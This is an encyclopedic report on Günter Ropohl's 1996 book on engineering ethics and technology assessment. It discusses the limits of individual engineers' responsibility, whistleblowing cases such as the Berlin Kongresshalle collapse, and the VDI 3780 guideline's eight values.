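# Günter Ropohl's "Ethik und Technikbewertung" (1996): ethics as technology assessment

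## Ropohl, the 1996 book and the debate it entered

*Ethik und Technikbewertung* ("Ethics and Technology Assessment", 1996) is a book by the German engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl (1939–2017) about how a society can steer its technology. Ropohl argues that appeals to the conscience of individual engineers will not do this, and that expert advice to politicians is not enough on its own. He wants to combine engineering ethics with technology assessment, the organised effort to work out what effects a technology may have and judge them against values.

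Suhrkamp published the book in Frankfurt am Main as number 1241 of its academic paperback series, *suhrkamp taschenbuch wissenschaft* (stw). Library cataloguers file it under both the professional ethics of engineers and the ethics of technology assessment. Each heading corresponds to a separate discussion, and Ropohl had taken part in both for years.

Ropohl restated the argument in *Verantwortung in der Ingenieurarbeit* (Ropohl, 2009), a chapter on responsibility in engineering work. He took some of its passages from the 1996 book and wrote that the book's analyses and conclusions still seemed current to him. He also cites the book for the synthesis of engineering ethics and technology assessment, but concedes that so far one can conceive of this synthesis only in theory. This account of the argument relies mainly on the chapter and on the introductory letter to *Funkkolleg Technik*, a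 radio course that Ropohl led with the philosopher Christoph Hubig shortly before the book came out.

### An engineer's philosophy of technology

Ropohl came to ethics from production engineering. Born in Cologne, he studied mechanical engineering and philosophy at the University of Stuttgart, where the philosopher Max Bense taught him. His engineering doctorate in 1970 was on flexible manufacturing systems and the automation of series production. In 1978 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in philosophy and sociology at Karlsruhe. His supervisor was the philosopher Hans Lenk, later his co-editor. The thesis appeared in 1979 as *Eine Systemtheorie der Technik* ("A Systems Theory of Technology"). From 1981 to 2004 Ropohl held a chair in Frankfurt for the philosophy of technology and for what he called general technology, the study of what all technologies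 have in common. He also helped write VDI 3780, the guideline on technology assessment that the Association of German Engineers (VDI) issued in 1991.

In his systems theory, Ropohl uses *Technik* to mean both useful, artificial objects and the actions through which people make and use them. An ethics of *Technik* therefore has to deal with firms, laboratories and households as well as devices.

The 1996 book relies on that theory's concept of the sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations and technical devices act together as one unit. A driver and a car together can cover 200 kilometres in two hours, which neither could do alone. Motorway traffic is a larger system of this kind, made up of thousands of drivers and cars, a road, traffic rules and an authority that runs the road. Ropohl uses the traffic jam to show how an effect that nobody wanted can arise when many people use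 a mass product exactly as its makers intended. He grants that a person with enough imagination could in principle foresee that such a thing may happen, but no individual can foresee whether and when it will, and no single driver has the power to prevent it.

So we have to examine the traffic as a whole. Ropohl thinks the same of new technology. In his view, its development has become detached from individuals and is now a function of complex sociotechnical systems. His case against a purely individual engineering ethics starts from this view.

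### Engineering ethics before 1996

Engineers raised the moral questions about their work before philosophers did. Grunwald (2013), in *Handbuch Technikethik*, a handbook on the ethics of technology, points to Friedrich Dessauer, who in the 1920s saw the meaning of technology in serving other people and held engineers responsible for providing that service. Machleidt (2009), in *Ethik der Technik als Ausgangspunkt für die Praxis der Technikfolgenbeurteilung*, quotes a passage in which Dessauer makes the value of a technical object rise with the human aim behind it and with how completely the object fulfils that aim, a measure that leaves out side effects.

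In May 1950, with the Second World War still recent, the VDI held a conference in Kassel on the responsibility of the engineer. The conference produced a six-paragraph creed for engineers. Heine (2016) observes in *Technik, Techniker und Verantwortung im 20. Jahrhundert in Deutschland* that the creed spells out what responsibility means in practice but makes no further use of the word. "Responsibility" did not become the usual term for moral problems of this kind until the 1970s.

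Also in the 1970s, a debate began about putting the profession's ethos into writing, either as a code or as an oath modelled on the Hippocratic oath. American associations had adopted codes decades earlier. In a chapter in the same volume as Ropohl's, Lenk compares the civil engineers' code of 1914 with the one that the American Association of Engineering Societies issued in 1984. Under both, engineers owe loyalty to employers and clients. But the older codes forbade engineers to criticise each other's work. Under the 1984 code, engineers are to seek criticism of their own work, formally inform employers or clients about dangers to the public and, if necessary, consider disclosing those dangers more widely.

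German engineering associations were slower to adopt codes of ethics. The association of German electrical engineers rejected a proposal to translate and adopt its American counterpart's code, and the VDI adopted its present ethical principles only several years after Ropohl's book. It is unclear how much a code would have changed. Lenk reports that many of the cases before the ethics committee of the American National Society of Professional Engineers concerned advertising and unfair competition, and fewer concerned the effects of engineering projects on society or the environment.

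Codes deal with how engineers behave in their jobs. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, asked in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979, "The Imperative of Responsibility") what people owe to the future once their technology can damage the conditions of human life. Grunwald credits the book with the breakthrough for philosophical debate about the ethics of technology. Heine gives it a slightly smaller role, saying that Jonas took up a change in moral vocabulary that was already under way and helped to establish it. According to Machleidt, Jonas wanted people to reject a technical option when its effects were uncertain.

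Philosophers disagreed about whether to weigh benefits against harms at all. Robert Spaemann argued in 1980 that the state had to keep nuclear power stations from going into operation, because their effects were irreversible and the living had no right to let their own preferences determine what later generations inherit. For such cases he wanted an unconditional ban. Lenk (1981), in *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht*, replied that by this standard nobody should ever have allowed motor traffic, which kills people every year, bystanders included, and whose roads and factories would cost even more to remove than disused reactors. Lenk kept the weighing but required it to count the foreseeable interests of later generations and not to endanger their chance of a life fit for human beings. Technology assessment presupposes something like Lenk's answer, since an unconditional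 ban leaves nothing to compare.

In the same essay, Lenk wrote that the ethical discussion of technology's consequences had scarcely begun in Germany and that philosophers had withdrawn to "the villa quarter of the mind". A search for "ethics and technology" found nothing in most databases, while Harvard had recently made professional ethics compulsory for undergraduates. Consequence assessment, which estimates a technology's possible effects, was already under way, but Lenk found it concerned with methods and political planning and largely internal to technology.

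Another obstacle was the belief that technology is neutral. Grunwald recalls that well into the 1990s, many people regarded technology as a mere means, so that only its use could raise moral questions. On this view, an engineer who develops a device is responsible only for doing the job well.

Lenk and Ropohl answered with *Technik und Ethik* (1987), a paperback collection that became a standard reference in the German debate. Machleidt finds its treatment of individual ethics very good but says it lacks a fuller discussion of technology assessment in its social context. Machleidt sees the turn towards the social side in *Technikbewertung*, which Walter Bungard and Lenk edited in 1988. The criticism fits the first edition of *Technik und Ethik* better than the second, because the editors added newer contributions on technology assessment for the 1993 edition, as Hubig and Ropohl mention in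 the radio course's reading list.

Ropohl had doubts about a purely moral solution well before 1996. In 1986 he wrote that moral rules are the rational idea, while laws ensure that society puts it into practice. For a colloquium in Berlin in 1987 and 1988, he chose as his title the question of whether a new ethics can master the ambivalences of technical progress at all.

### Technology assessment and its two German names

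Technology assessment developed around parliaments rather than in the engineering profession. From the 1960s, above all in the United States, people discussed how to examine technical development critically and steer it politically. One result was the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress scientific advice and became the model for similar bodies in other countries. Hubig and Ropohl date its foundation to 1973. The German parliament set up its own office in 1990, and Baden-Württemberg founded a technology assessment academy in Stuttgart soon afterwards.

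Hubig and Ropohl attribute the demand for such bodies to a change in scale. The smoke of a preindustrial ironworks harmed the neighbourhood, and people could repair part of the damage. Radioactive waste will trouble later generations for longer than anyone can foresee, and burning fossil fuels affects the climate of the whole earth. A large technology also uses so much raw material, energy, labour and time that choosing it means giving up something else, which makes mistakes hard to reverse.

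German has two translations for the English term. At first *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, literally the estimating of technology's consequences, was the more common, partly because it allowed Germans to keep the English abbreviation TA. *Technikbewertung*, the valuing of technology, came into use beside it, and by the time of the radio course experts had settled into two habits:

| Who uses the terms | *Technikbewertung* | *Technikfolgenabschätzung* |
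|---|---|---|
| The authors of VDI 3780 and others | the whole process | one step in it, the estimating of possible consequences |
| Mainly institutions that produce assessment studies | the valuing that goes on at every step | the whole process |

Hubig and Ropohl see no difference in substance worth mentioning between the two words, and they let contributors to their course use them interchangeably. The difference still matters a little for Ropohl's title. In the VDI's usage, which this report follows, *Technikbewertung* means technology assessment as a whole, but a reader used to the narrower meaning could think the book is only about value judgements.

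The radio course was a *Funkkolleg*, a distance-learning programme that five German public broadcasters ran with an institute in Tübingen. Its title was *Technik: einschätzen – beurteilen – bewerten*, roughly "Technology: estimating, judging, valuing". TU Darmstadt's *Veröffentlichungen Hubig*, a list of Hubig's publications, dates the course volume to 1994. This fits the introductory letter, in which Hubig and Ropohl recommend a 1993 textbook as newly published. According to the same list, Hubig had edited a volume on the ethics of institutional action in 1981, so both leaders of the course were already interested in more than the individual conscience.

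The three verbs in the title name different tasks. To estimate is to find out what a technology may do, often while experts disagree. To judge is to bring a finding under a concept, by asking whether it is an opportunity or a risk, whether the risk is tolerable, and whether the benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. Valuing leads to a decision about what to do. The law offers a standard for that decision in some cases, such as liability for accidents, but it regulates little of how people plan, design, buy and use technology. Where the law gives no standard, Hubig and Ropohl turn to ethics.

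The first six units of the course cover judgement and ethics, and units 7 to 17 cover estimation. Hubig and Ropohl explain that they start with judgement because how people judge influences what they look for when they estimate consequences. On their account, even "risk" and "benefit" depend on earlier ethical decisions. If they are right, technology assessment cannot leave the facts to engineers and involve ethicists only at the end.

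Hubig and Ropohl also did not want to leave the matter to experts. Following an argument in Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, they concede that only another physician can assess a physician's technical skill, but the patient can tell whether the treatment has worked. In the same way, people who live with traffic noise know something about it that counts as more than private opinion. Hubig and Ropohl point to American panels of educated laypeople, who work through the positions of the parties to a dispute and make the arguments public. They also point to German attempts to follow these panels, such as an organised public discussion of energy policy in Baden-Württemberg.

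They acknowledged that a technology's consequences are uncertain, and so are the values to apply, because people's interests differ. They also acknowledged that it is uncertain who is responsible for what. Those who might be responsible include laypeople in their private lives, experts whose decisions shape how a technology develops, entrepreneurs who choose how to dispose of production waste, and politicians who decide whether to fund a technical system.

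## Why individual engineers cannot carry the responsibility alone

On 21 May 1980, part of the roof of the Kongresshalle, a conference hall in Berlin, collapsed, killing one person and injuring four. Few people were using the hall that day; otherwise hundreds might have died. Ropohl opens his chapter in Maring's *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (2009) with an engineer who had warned of the danger years earlier.

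The engineer had led the development of prestressed concrete, which is strengthened with tensioned steel, at one of the companies that built the hall. He had also played a leading part in the hall's construction. In 1973 he recognised that the structure needed repairs, and he told the company's board so several times, in person and in writing. The company did not want to act of its own accord and told him to keep silent. Relations at work became so bad that he took early retirement under a settlement in the labour court. He never alerted the public, because he felt loyal to the company and did not want to discredit his field.

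Ropohl dates the collapse to May 1981, a year too late. The House of World Cultures, which now occupies the building, and Helmerich and Zunkel's *Partial collapse of the Berlin Congress Hall on May 21st, 1980* (2014) both date it to 1980. The engineer's discovery therefore came seven years before the collapse, not eight, as Ropohl writes.

More importantly, the accounts disagree about the warning signs. Helmerich and Zunkel write that nobody detected any early sign of failure. Ropohl reports that, according to experts, an informed observer looking for outward signs could have found them. Both may be right if the engineer knew of the weakness from the design and his knowledge stayed inside the company. But Ropohl does not name the engineer, and the story of the warning depends on Ropohl's account.

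The causes are better documented. Investigators found that poor structural planning and poor construction had let corrosion break the steel tendons in the roof. The expert report *Teileinsturz der Kongresshalle Berlin* adds that engineers knew less in 1957 than in 1980 about how such steel cracks under stress and corrosion. So part of the danger may have been unforeseeable when the hall was built, although one of its builders could foresee a failure by 1973.

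### Seven questions about responsibility

Ropohl starts from an idea he takes from the sociologist Max Weber, that people must answer for the foreseeable consequences of what they do. He breaks it down into seven questions, each with three possible answers:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | an individual | a corporation | society |
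| For what? | an action | a product | an omission |
| For which consequences? | foreseeable | unforeseeable | remote and late |
| On what grounds? | moral rules | social values | state laws |
| Before whom? | one's conscience | other people's judgement | a court |
| When? | beforehand | at the time | afterwards |
| How? | actively | virtually | passively |

The format comes from the astronomer Fritz Zwicky. Picking one answer from each row gives a type of responsibility, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 types in theory. Some of them make no sense, such as a responsibility to think beforehand about a consequence that nobody can foresee.

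Legal liability is one combination of answers in the table. An individual acts with foreseeable consequences, and a court afterwards applies state law, holds that person to account and may order compensation. It combines the first answer to the first three questions with the third answer to the other four.

In the usual picture of the responsible engineer, the first answer applies throughout, sometimes with products added to actions. Before acting, this engineer considers all conceivable effects of a project and checks them against society's values. If an effect is unacceptable, the engineer changes the design, or gives up the project if no change will help. The engineer answers first to conscience, but must also be ready to justify the decision to others.

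In the Kongresshalle case, the main failing from 1973 onwards was a corporation's omission, and one of its own engineers had foreseen the consequences. The case therefore fits neither combination. If engineering ethics deals only with the first column, we can use it to ask whether the engineer did enough, but it is of little help in judging the board.

### What engineers can do

Ropohl thinks engineers still have moral responsibilities. He expects them to keep up with the state of the art and to work carefully, though he thinks careful work has moral value only if the task itself is justifiable. He also expects them to know the relevant law and make sure people in their own area obey it, since state inspectors cannot be everywhere.

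Above all, engineers should ask what their work is for. Ropohl thinks most of them know, and that an average imagination is enough to picture some of the consequences. They can list the side effects of a technical principle, such as noise or electromagnetic fields. Nobody needs special training to see that a railway line should not run past bedroom windows. When engineers cannot judge an effect themselves, such as whether a device's radiation harms the body, they should voice their suspicion and press for the right specialists to examine it.

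Ropohl's example of a missed chance is the mobile phone. The engineers who first saw its potential could also have imagined people telephoning everywhere and all the time, and pointed out that society would need rules about when and where to use it. Engineers learn about a new technology before anyone else, and he thinks this head start creates a duty. They can raise concerns with colleagues and superiors, in professional associations and with bodies that carry out technology assessment. He reserves two steps for extreme cases, refusing to do the work and whistleblowing (alerting the public to a danger or abuse inside one's own organisation).

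### Four limits on the individual

Ropohl's argument against relying on individuals begins with the Roman law principle that nobody has a duty beyond their abilities. He adds that responsibility rests on a causal link between a person, an action and its consequences, so a person's responsibility extends no further than their power to act. He then argues that an individual engineer has little of this power.

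No single engineer can know enough ecology, psychology, sociology and law to judge everything a technology may do. Engineers work to deadlines, and the less they know about a field, the longer they need to get even a rough view of the technology's effects there. They also have no more right than other citizens to decide what is good for everyone, and an engineer who made private values the general standard would be guilty of technocratic presumption. Accepted norms are enough in simple cases, but in complicated ones Ropohl wants everyone involved or affected to work out an answer together. He says that nobody may take a technical risk against the will of the people it affects. Taken literally, that would let one objector stop a motorway, so the discussion would need a rule for settling disagreements.

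The second limit is the division of labour, which Ropohl traces through several stages. Manufacturers make things that other people use. If a device has only one purpose, its makers bear full responsibility for the consequences of its use. But engineers who build a diesel engine for vehicles cannot always know whether the buyer will put it in a bulldozer or a missile launcher, and the makers of a microchip know even less about how it will be used. They can only make foreseeable misuse harder. They also cannot control the effects of mass use, such as the motorway jam.

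Inside the manufacturer, too, dozens or hundreds of specialists work on one task. In Ropohl's example, one specialist asks the right question, another thinks of a possible solution, and a third remembers making something similar work before. None of them would have found the solution alone, and later they can hardly say who contributed what, or who should have thought of a harmful side effect. The company also sets the goals they work towards. Other companies and public bodies influence the same technology, partly as partners and partly as rivals, and nobody can foresee the result.

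Employment law is the third limit. More than three quarters of engineers are employees or civil servants. By signing their contracts, they accept the employer's right to instruct them and to expect confidentiality. Ropohl concludes that they have signed away much of their moral freedom.

He tests this on what German lawyers call the doctors' case. A pharmaceutical company asked medical researchers to study a drug meant to protect people against radiation. They refused because the military might use it in a nuclear war, and the company dismissed them. According to Ropohl, they finally won before the Federal Labour Court. The court recognised their right to a subjective decision of conscience and held that it would be unconstitutional for outsiders to review that decision.

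The ruling helps less than it seems to. An employee who refuses work is protected from dismissal only if the employer can offer other work, which outsiders often find hard to check. The company can also give the project to someone with fewer scruples. In the Kongresshalle case, employees had no task to refuse, because the company's wrong was failing to make repairs.

Lenk, in the same volume, describes an electronics specialist who worked on the instruments of the Kalkar nuclear power station and doubted that the safety equipment was reliable. His employer told him that other systems would catch any errors and threatened legal action if he went public. When he did, the company dismissed him and later sued him. The court upheld his right to call the reactor dangerous, but apparently nothing changed at the plant. The case came from an anonymous survey that Ropohl led in the VDI's newspaper,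 which brought in only nine relevant cases. The low number could mean that all was well in Germany, as some people concluded, or that many engineers keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, as Ropohl suspects.

The fourth limit is the market. Ropohl finds that companies that override an engineer's concern about safety or health usually do so because they fear for their competitive position. Lenk's example is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could tear open in a rear-end collision. By his account, Ford rejected an eleven-dollar plastic buffer because it had calculated that paying damages for about 180 deaths a year would be cheaper. Ropohl also notes that liberal economic theory leaves the direction of technology to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", and he thinks it absurd to ask individual engineers to supply the values that the economic order leaves out.

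Ropohl does not think all these limits are permanent. Better training could give engineers more of the knowledge and judgement they lack. Changes in employment law and economic policy could ease the third and fourth limits considerably or even remove them, though he expects no thorough reform until the public becomes more sceptical of unrestricted freedom for producers. But no individual ethics can remove the division of labour, so companies, associations and the state have to take on what individuals cannot do. At present, he writes, individuals are overburdened, companies are unwilling, and law and politics are undecided. Hubig's *Verantwortung für die Technik* also treats responsibility for technology as a problem of institutions.

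### Is a small share still a share?

Ropohl concludes from the division of labour that individual responsibility shrinks to co-responsibility, a marginal share that people can often measure only afterwards, if at all. He also concludes that nobody can be personally responsible for what happens at the level of a system. His argument supports the first conclusion but not the second, because if a small enough share counted as nothing, any team could escape responsibility by adding members. Making the company responsible does not fully solve this, because people make the company's decisions.

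The Roman principle frees the Kongresshalle engineer only from a duty to repair the roof, which he had no power to do. He still had a duty to warn the board, which he could do and did. Lenk, following the philosopher John Ladd, describes moral responsibility in technology as non-exclusive, meaning that many people can bear it together. On this view, one need not divide responsibility into percentages before asking what each person was able to do.

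Power is also unevenly distributed among engineers, as Lenk's account of the Challenger disaster shows. On the evening before the space shuttle's launch in January 1986, engineers at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol advised against it, because cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Robert Lund, the deputy head of engineering, agreed and reported this to his superior, Jerry Mason, who told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund gave in and approved the launch, and seven astronauts died. Lund and Mason were also engineers, but the hierarchy that left other engineers powerless gave them a great deal of power, so the limits Ropohl describes apply much less to them.

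The Kongresshalle is an odd opening example for an argument that starts with the limits of engineers' knowledge. The building's engineer understood the structure and knew of the danger, and the need for a safe roof requires no public debate, but he lacked power over his employer. The case therefore supports only the limit set by employment law, and only in part. By Ropohl's own account, loyalty kept the engineer from going public, so legal protection might not have changed his mind.

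Most known cases have the same bias. A dispute reaches a labour court only if someone has noticed a danger and objected, so harm that nobody foresaw goes unrecorded there. Collections of such cases can show what happens to people who give warnings, but not how often ignorance is the real obstacle. Ropohl has to rely on general reasoning to support ignorance as a limit.

Some warnings do work. Three engineers on San Francisco's BART rail system found serious faults in its automatic train control and took them to the board after their superiors dismissed their concerns. They lost their jobs, but Lenk believes they prevented fatal accidents. In another of his cases, an engineer developing a prosthesis got nowhere with warnings until the American electrical engineers' association, the IEEE, took up the matter through its ethics committee and got the changes made. Ropohl is probably too gloomy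 about what individuals can achieve. Still, the prosthesis engineer, who succeeded without sacrificing himself, had the support of an organisation, which is what Ropohl wants for engineers in general.

### Lenk's alternative

Lenk agrees that appeals to individuals will usually not solve the problem, but he distinguishes more kinds of responsibility. People are responsible for what they do and what they fail to do. Some, such as inspectors, have a special responsibility to prevent harm. Parents may be liable for damage their children caused. Leaders answer for the organisations they represent, and people with power over the future have a duty of care, which Jonas emphasised. Lenk also thinks companies can have moral responsibility, though he does not regard them as moral persons.

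Lenk differs from Ropohl mainly on role responsibility, the duty to do what one's job requires. Ropohl leaves it out of the ethics of engineering because fulfilling a role can be admirable or terrible, depending on the task, and the Mafia has well-defined roles too. Lenk keeps role responsibility but ranks it lower. Under one of his twenty priority rules, universal moral responsibility, which applies to anyone in a comparable situation, generally comes before the duties of a role. Other rules put inalienable moral rights before the prevention of harm, and the prevention of harm before benefits. Lenk also adopts the principle, from a German technical standard, that safety comes before economy in cases of doubt.

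The Mafia example shows that a role cannot justify itself, but a role can still create moral duties when its task is acceptable. An inspector who has agreed to check a bridge, for example, owes the public more than a passer-by does. Ropohl partly admits this when he says that engineers with a justifiable task are morally responsible for doing it conscientiously.

Lenk's list also describes the conflict in the Kongresshalle case better. The engineer felt a duty to his employer as well as to the people under the roof. If loyalty to an employer has no moral weight, he was under pressure but faced no moral conflict. Lenk can recognize a real moral conflict and still say which duty should normally take priority. But his ranking would not have saved the engineer's career. Lenk doubts that many people will choose to be heroes if they must also be martyrs, and he wants professional bodies to support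 their codes with working procedures.

### What the law has changed

Ropohl wrote in 2009 that German courts had until very recently refused to excuse employees who broke confidentiality for reasons of conscience, and that the first attempts to give whistleblowers legal protection began only in 2008. This part of his account is out of date, because Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act came into force on 2 July 2023 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, 2023).

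The government's bill in the Bundestag let whistleblowers choose freely between an internal and an external reporting office. It also set conditions for going public and protected those who met its requirements against dismissal and other reprisals. The Act bans reprisals, provides a right to damages and reverses the burden of proof. If whistleblowers claim that they have suffered at work because of a report, the employer has to prove otherwise. An article in the trade journal Compliance (2025) stresses the practical importance of this rule.

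The employers' federation BDA objected in *Richtlinie zum Hinweisgeberschutz maßvoll umsetzen* (2022) that people in Germany had long been able to report suspected breaches without fear of reprisals and that companies put this into practice. The Kalkar case is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for earlier decades. It is still unclear how well the Act works. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz 2026* (2026), a promotional article for businesses, the justice ministry has begun the evaluation that the Act requires.

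An engineer in the same position as the one at the Kongresshalle could now turn to an external office without going to the press. This partly provides what Ropohl found lacking in 1973, a neutral body that could step in discreetly. The Act protects reports of some, but not all, breaches of law. A report about the hall might have qualified, since the magazine schadenprisma (1981) traced defects in it to violations of building rules in force when it was built. The Act still falls short of the unconditional protection against dismissal that Ropohl demanded for whistleblowers and for people who refuse work on grounds of conscience. He also expected that no law would protect whistleblowers from the hostility of the people around them.

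The third limit is therefore weaker than it was in 2009, but the division of labour has not changed. The Act also does little about lawful harm. An engineer who foresaw how mobile phones would disturb other people had no breach of law to report. Neither did the researchers in the doctors' case, since they objected to a possible military use of a lawful drug.

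## How institutions are to assess technology, and the VDI guideline

If individuals cannot carry the responsibility for technology alone, they need help. Ropohl bases this help on the principle of subsidiarity, an idea from Catholic social teaching that Pope Pius XI set out in a 1931 encyclical. Under this principle, higher levels of society should let people do what they can themselves and support them where they cannot. In his chapter in Maring's volume, Ropohl applies the principle to engineers, with companies, associations and politics as the higher levels.

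Engineers still have the duties they are able to fulfil. Ropohl's synthesis of engineering ethics and technology assessment makes sense because engineers and assessment bodies need each other. Engineers learn about a new technology early but have little say over it. An assessment body can consult specialists and the people affected, but it needs someone to tell it which new technologies are being developed.

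### Who does what

To prepare engineers for their part, Ropohl wants engineering schools to devote a fifth to a third of their teaching, or 12 to 20 months of a five-year degree, to the social side of technology and to ethical and political judgement. Graduates would still need to consult ecologists, psychologists and lawyers, but they would know when to do so and could follow the answers. Ropohl does not say which technical subjects should be cut. He had little hope that universities would make this change, because he thought the switch to bachelor's and master's degrees had preserved the old narrow specialisation. Practising engineers could catch up through further training, though he complains that industry would rather pay for whatever courses are in fashion.

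Professional associations would help engineers who come into conflict with their employers. Ropohl proposes a neutral body, either an ombudsman or a commission for engineering ethics, that engineers could turn to before the dispute becomes open. The engineer in the Kongresshalle case wished in hindsight for such a body. Ropohl also suggests awards for especially responsible conduct and a support fund for engineers whose stand has got them into financial difficulty. Lenk and Maring (1996), in *Technikbewertung*, add that the association as a whole has a duty to keep up the standard of training in the profession, which nobody could demand of a single member.

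Companies make most decisions about new technology, and business considerations dominate those decisions. In a manuscript that Lenk and Maring quote, Ropohl argues that government plays only a limited part in technical development, since companies make most technology and private households use most of it. He wants science, politics, law, business and culture to steer technology together. Lenk and Maring imagine a round table, or something like the "concerted action" that West Germany once used to pursue full employment, stable prices, growth and a balance of payments. They also want the state to do more than advise parliament. Courts need expertise in technology assessment too, for example to decide whether a manufacturer is liable for a risk that arose during development.

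The people affected should also take part, especially in local projects. But a round table needs a way to reach decisions, and companies that Ropohl himself calls unwilling have little reason to join it unless the law requires them to.

### Assessing a technology while it takes shape

In 1985 Ropohl also called for an innovative technology assessment that would begin during a technology's development and help to shape it. He criticized existing assessment as reactive, because assessors waited until a technology had taken a definite form before they studied its consequences and advised politicians.

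Ropohl also thought assessors had started too early, before anyone had a tested theory of how technologies develop or how they affect nature and society. Without one, assessors could not know which consequences to expect or where to intervene. He wanted both case studies and a theory of technical change. He further accused assessors of determinism, because they treated a device's consequences as automatic and left society only to adapt to them.

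In *Weg von TA*, Petermann (1992) replied to Ropohl and other critics that the original American concept had already promised what they were demanding. The politician Emilio Daddario had wanted people to identify a technology's effects "in advance of their crystallization" and act against the harmful ones. The concept also required assessors to look for indirect effects, involve the people affected and set out alternatives, including non-technical ones. Petermann thought the critics were confusing this concept with its implementation. He also knew of hardly any critic who had evaluated actual assessment studies.

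Petermann admits that the practice was often technocratic and too closely tailored to the interests of the usual decision-makers. Much of Ropohl's criticism therefore still holds, since a reform can be worthwhile even if the founders wanted the same thing. An early start also does not answer the objection that advice to politicians reaches only some of the people who shape a technology.

Petermann has the better argument about the need for a theory. He points out that even studies of past innovations can roughly describe what drove them but not really explain it. Assessors looking ahead have less evidence, and waiting for a theory would make them start even later. Petermann thinks systematic guidance from studies of past innovations is enough. He also mentions information technology projects in which assessors built prototypes to learn about possible consequences, which is close to what Ropohl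 was asking for.

Both still face a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change.

### VDI 3780

Ropohl helped to write the first edition of VDI 3780, which dates from March 1991. The VDI's *Technikbewertung* (2000), an edition in German and English, replaced it in September 2000. The German text is authoritative.

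In the guideline, the VDI defines technology assessment as a planned, systematic and organised procedure. Assessors analyse the state of a technology and how it could develop. They estimate the direct and indirect consequences of the technology and of possible alternatives, and judge these consequences by defined goals and values. From this they work out options for action, so that suitable institutions can make well-founded decisions. Because the definition includes alternatives and options, it leaves room for the innovative assessment that Ropohl wanted.

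The guideline has chapters on definitions, value systems, values in technical action, methods and institutions. The methods in its annex include expert surveys, scenarios and cost-benefit analysis. The chapter on values gives about a page to whether a technology works and about four to personal development and the quality of society, where engineers probably need more help.

Some of the definitions explain how the list of goals grows during an assessment. *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*, Lehrerfortbildung BW's lightly edited version for teachers, defines a goal as a possible state of affairs that someone wants to bring about, and a means as something that serves to reach it. When people identify the other consequences of using a means, they usually discover further goals that these consequences fulfil or frustrate. The planners of a railway line, for instance, may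 start with travel times and add undisturbed sleep as a goal once they consider the noise. Assessors therefore have to judge all the other consequences of a means as well as whether it achieves its declared goal, and they need values to obtain the criteria for doing so.

The VDI names eight values: functioning, economy, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, personal development and the quality of society. According to Lehrerfortbildung BW, one value may be part of another or a means to it, and pursuing one may make another harder to achieve or leave it unaffected. For example, a machine that uses less material works more efficiently and costs less to run, so functioning supports economy. An extra safety device may make the machine more expensive, in which case safety competes with economy.

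The final chapter discusses where in society people assess technology and how institutions could take on the task. Lenk and Maring find this part rather brief. They want assessment to happen in several places at once, including industry, government funding programmes, universities and engineering associations, and to continue from the planning of a product until it goes out of service.

### The mobile phone as an illustration

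Ropohl's example of the mobile phone helps show how the eight values apply to a technology. The points below about disturbance, rules and radiation are his, but the rest of the illustration comes from neither him nor the VDI.

| Value | Part of what the VDI includes | Questions about the mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning | reliability, service life, efficiency | Does a call go through? How long does the battery last? |
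| Economy | costs, profit, growth of the company | Does the network pay for itself? |
| Prosperity | meeting demand, jobs, fair distribution | Do remote villages get a signal? |
| Safety | protecting life and limb, reducing risk | How many people can call for help, and how many drivers will the phone distract? |
| Health | physical and mental well-being | Does the radiation do harm? Do people sleep worse if others can always reach them? |
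| Environmental quality | landscape, resources, waste | Where do the masts stand, and what happens to old phones? |
| Personal development | freedom of action, information, privacy | What can people do with the phone, and who learns where they are? |
| Quality of society | social contact, participation, order | Do families stay in touch? Can passengers on a train have some quiet? |

Good phone coverage supports safety, because people can call an ambulance from more places. Profit conflicts with quiet if the operator earns more when people make more calls. Some conflicts also arise within a single value. A phone gives its owner more freedom of action and may reduce that of the person in the next seat, and both effects belong under personal development. Assessors who gave each value one overall mark would miss this kind of conflict.

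The example also shows how the synthesis could work. Engineers at the manufacturer notice early that people will be able to phone anywhere, so they can add a silent mode while still designing the device, which is innovative assessment on a small scale. They can also report the suspicion about radiation, which specialists then have to examine. The manufacturer has to pay for the design work and listen to the warnings. Passengers and railway companies are better placed to decide where calls are a nuisance, while only the state can ban drivers from holding a phone. Much of this depends on engineers speaking up in time, although no engineer could do all of it.

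### Which value comes first?

The list of values does not settle what to do when they conflict. Lehrerfortbildung BW tells teachers that the VDI's diagram of the eight values provides neither a rule of priority nor a philosophical justification for preferring one value to another. Lenk and Maring similarly find the values too general for planning and decisions. They think describing how values compete is necessary for settling a conflict but not enough. They also point out that the guideline does not deal directly with ethical questions or distinguish between kinds of responsibility, so by itself it is not yet the synthesis Ropohl was looking for.

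Lenk and Maring use Ford's calculation for the Pinto to show how badly assessment can go wrong. Ford estimated that fitting the missing part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about 137 million dollars, while the benefit of preventing the expected deaths and injuries and the loss of 2,100 cars would be 49.5 million. Lenk and Maring add that Ford had assumed too few accidents, so the calculation was wrong even in business terms. Even with correct figures, weighing savings against people's lives would still be a moral mistake.

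Ropohl has a rule against this. He writes that people must prevent evils in any case but do not necessarily have to increase goods. In the Pinto case, people burning to death is an evil and a cheaper car is a good, so Ford should have fitted the part. The philosopher Konrad Ott later applied the rule to German electricity policy. Lenk's priority rule is weaker, since Lenk and Maring say only that preventing harm *generally* comes before benefits.

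The weaker version is easier to defend, because a duty to prevent every evil "in any case" would require a ban on motor traffic, as Lenk had objected to Spaemann. The rule also doesn't settle cases with evils on both sides. A ban on mobile phones would prevent some road deaths and cause others, because people could no longer call for help from the roadside. A company might describe lost profits as an evil by pointing to the jobs that depend on them. Ropohl's rule is most useful where one side faces serious harm and the other would only lose a convenience. In other cases, people still have to discuss how serious and how likely the evils are.

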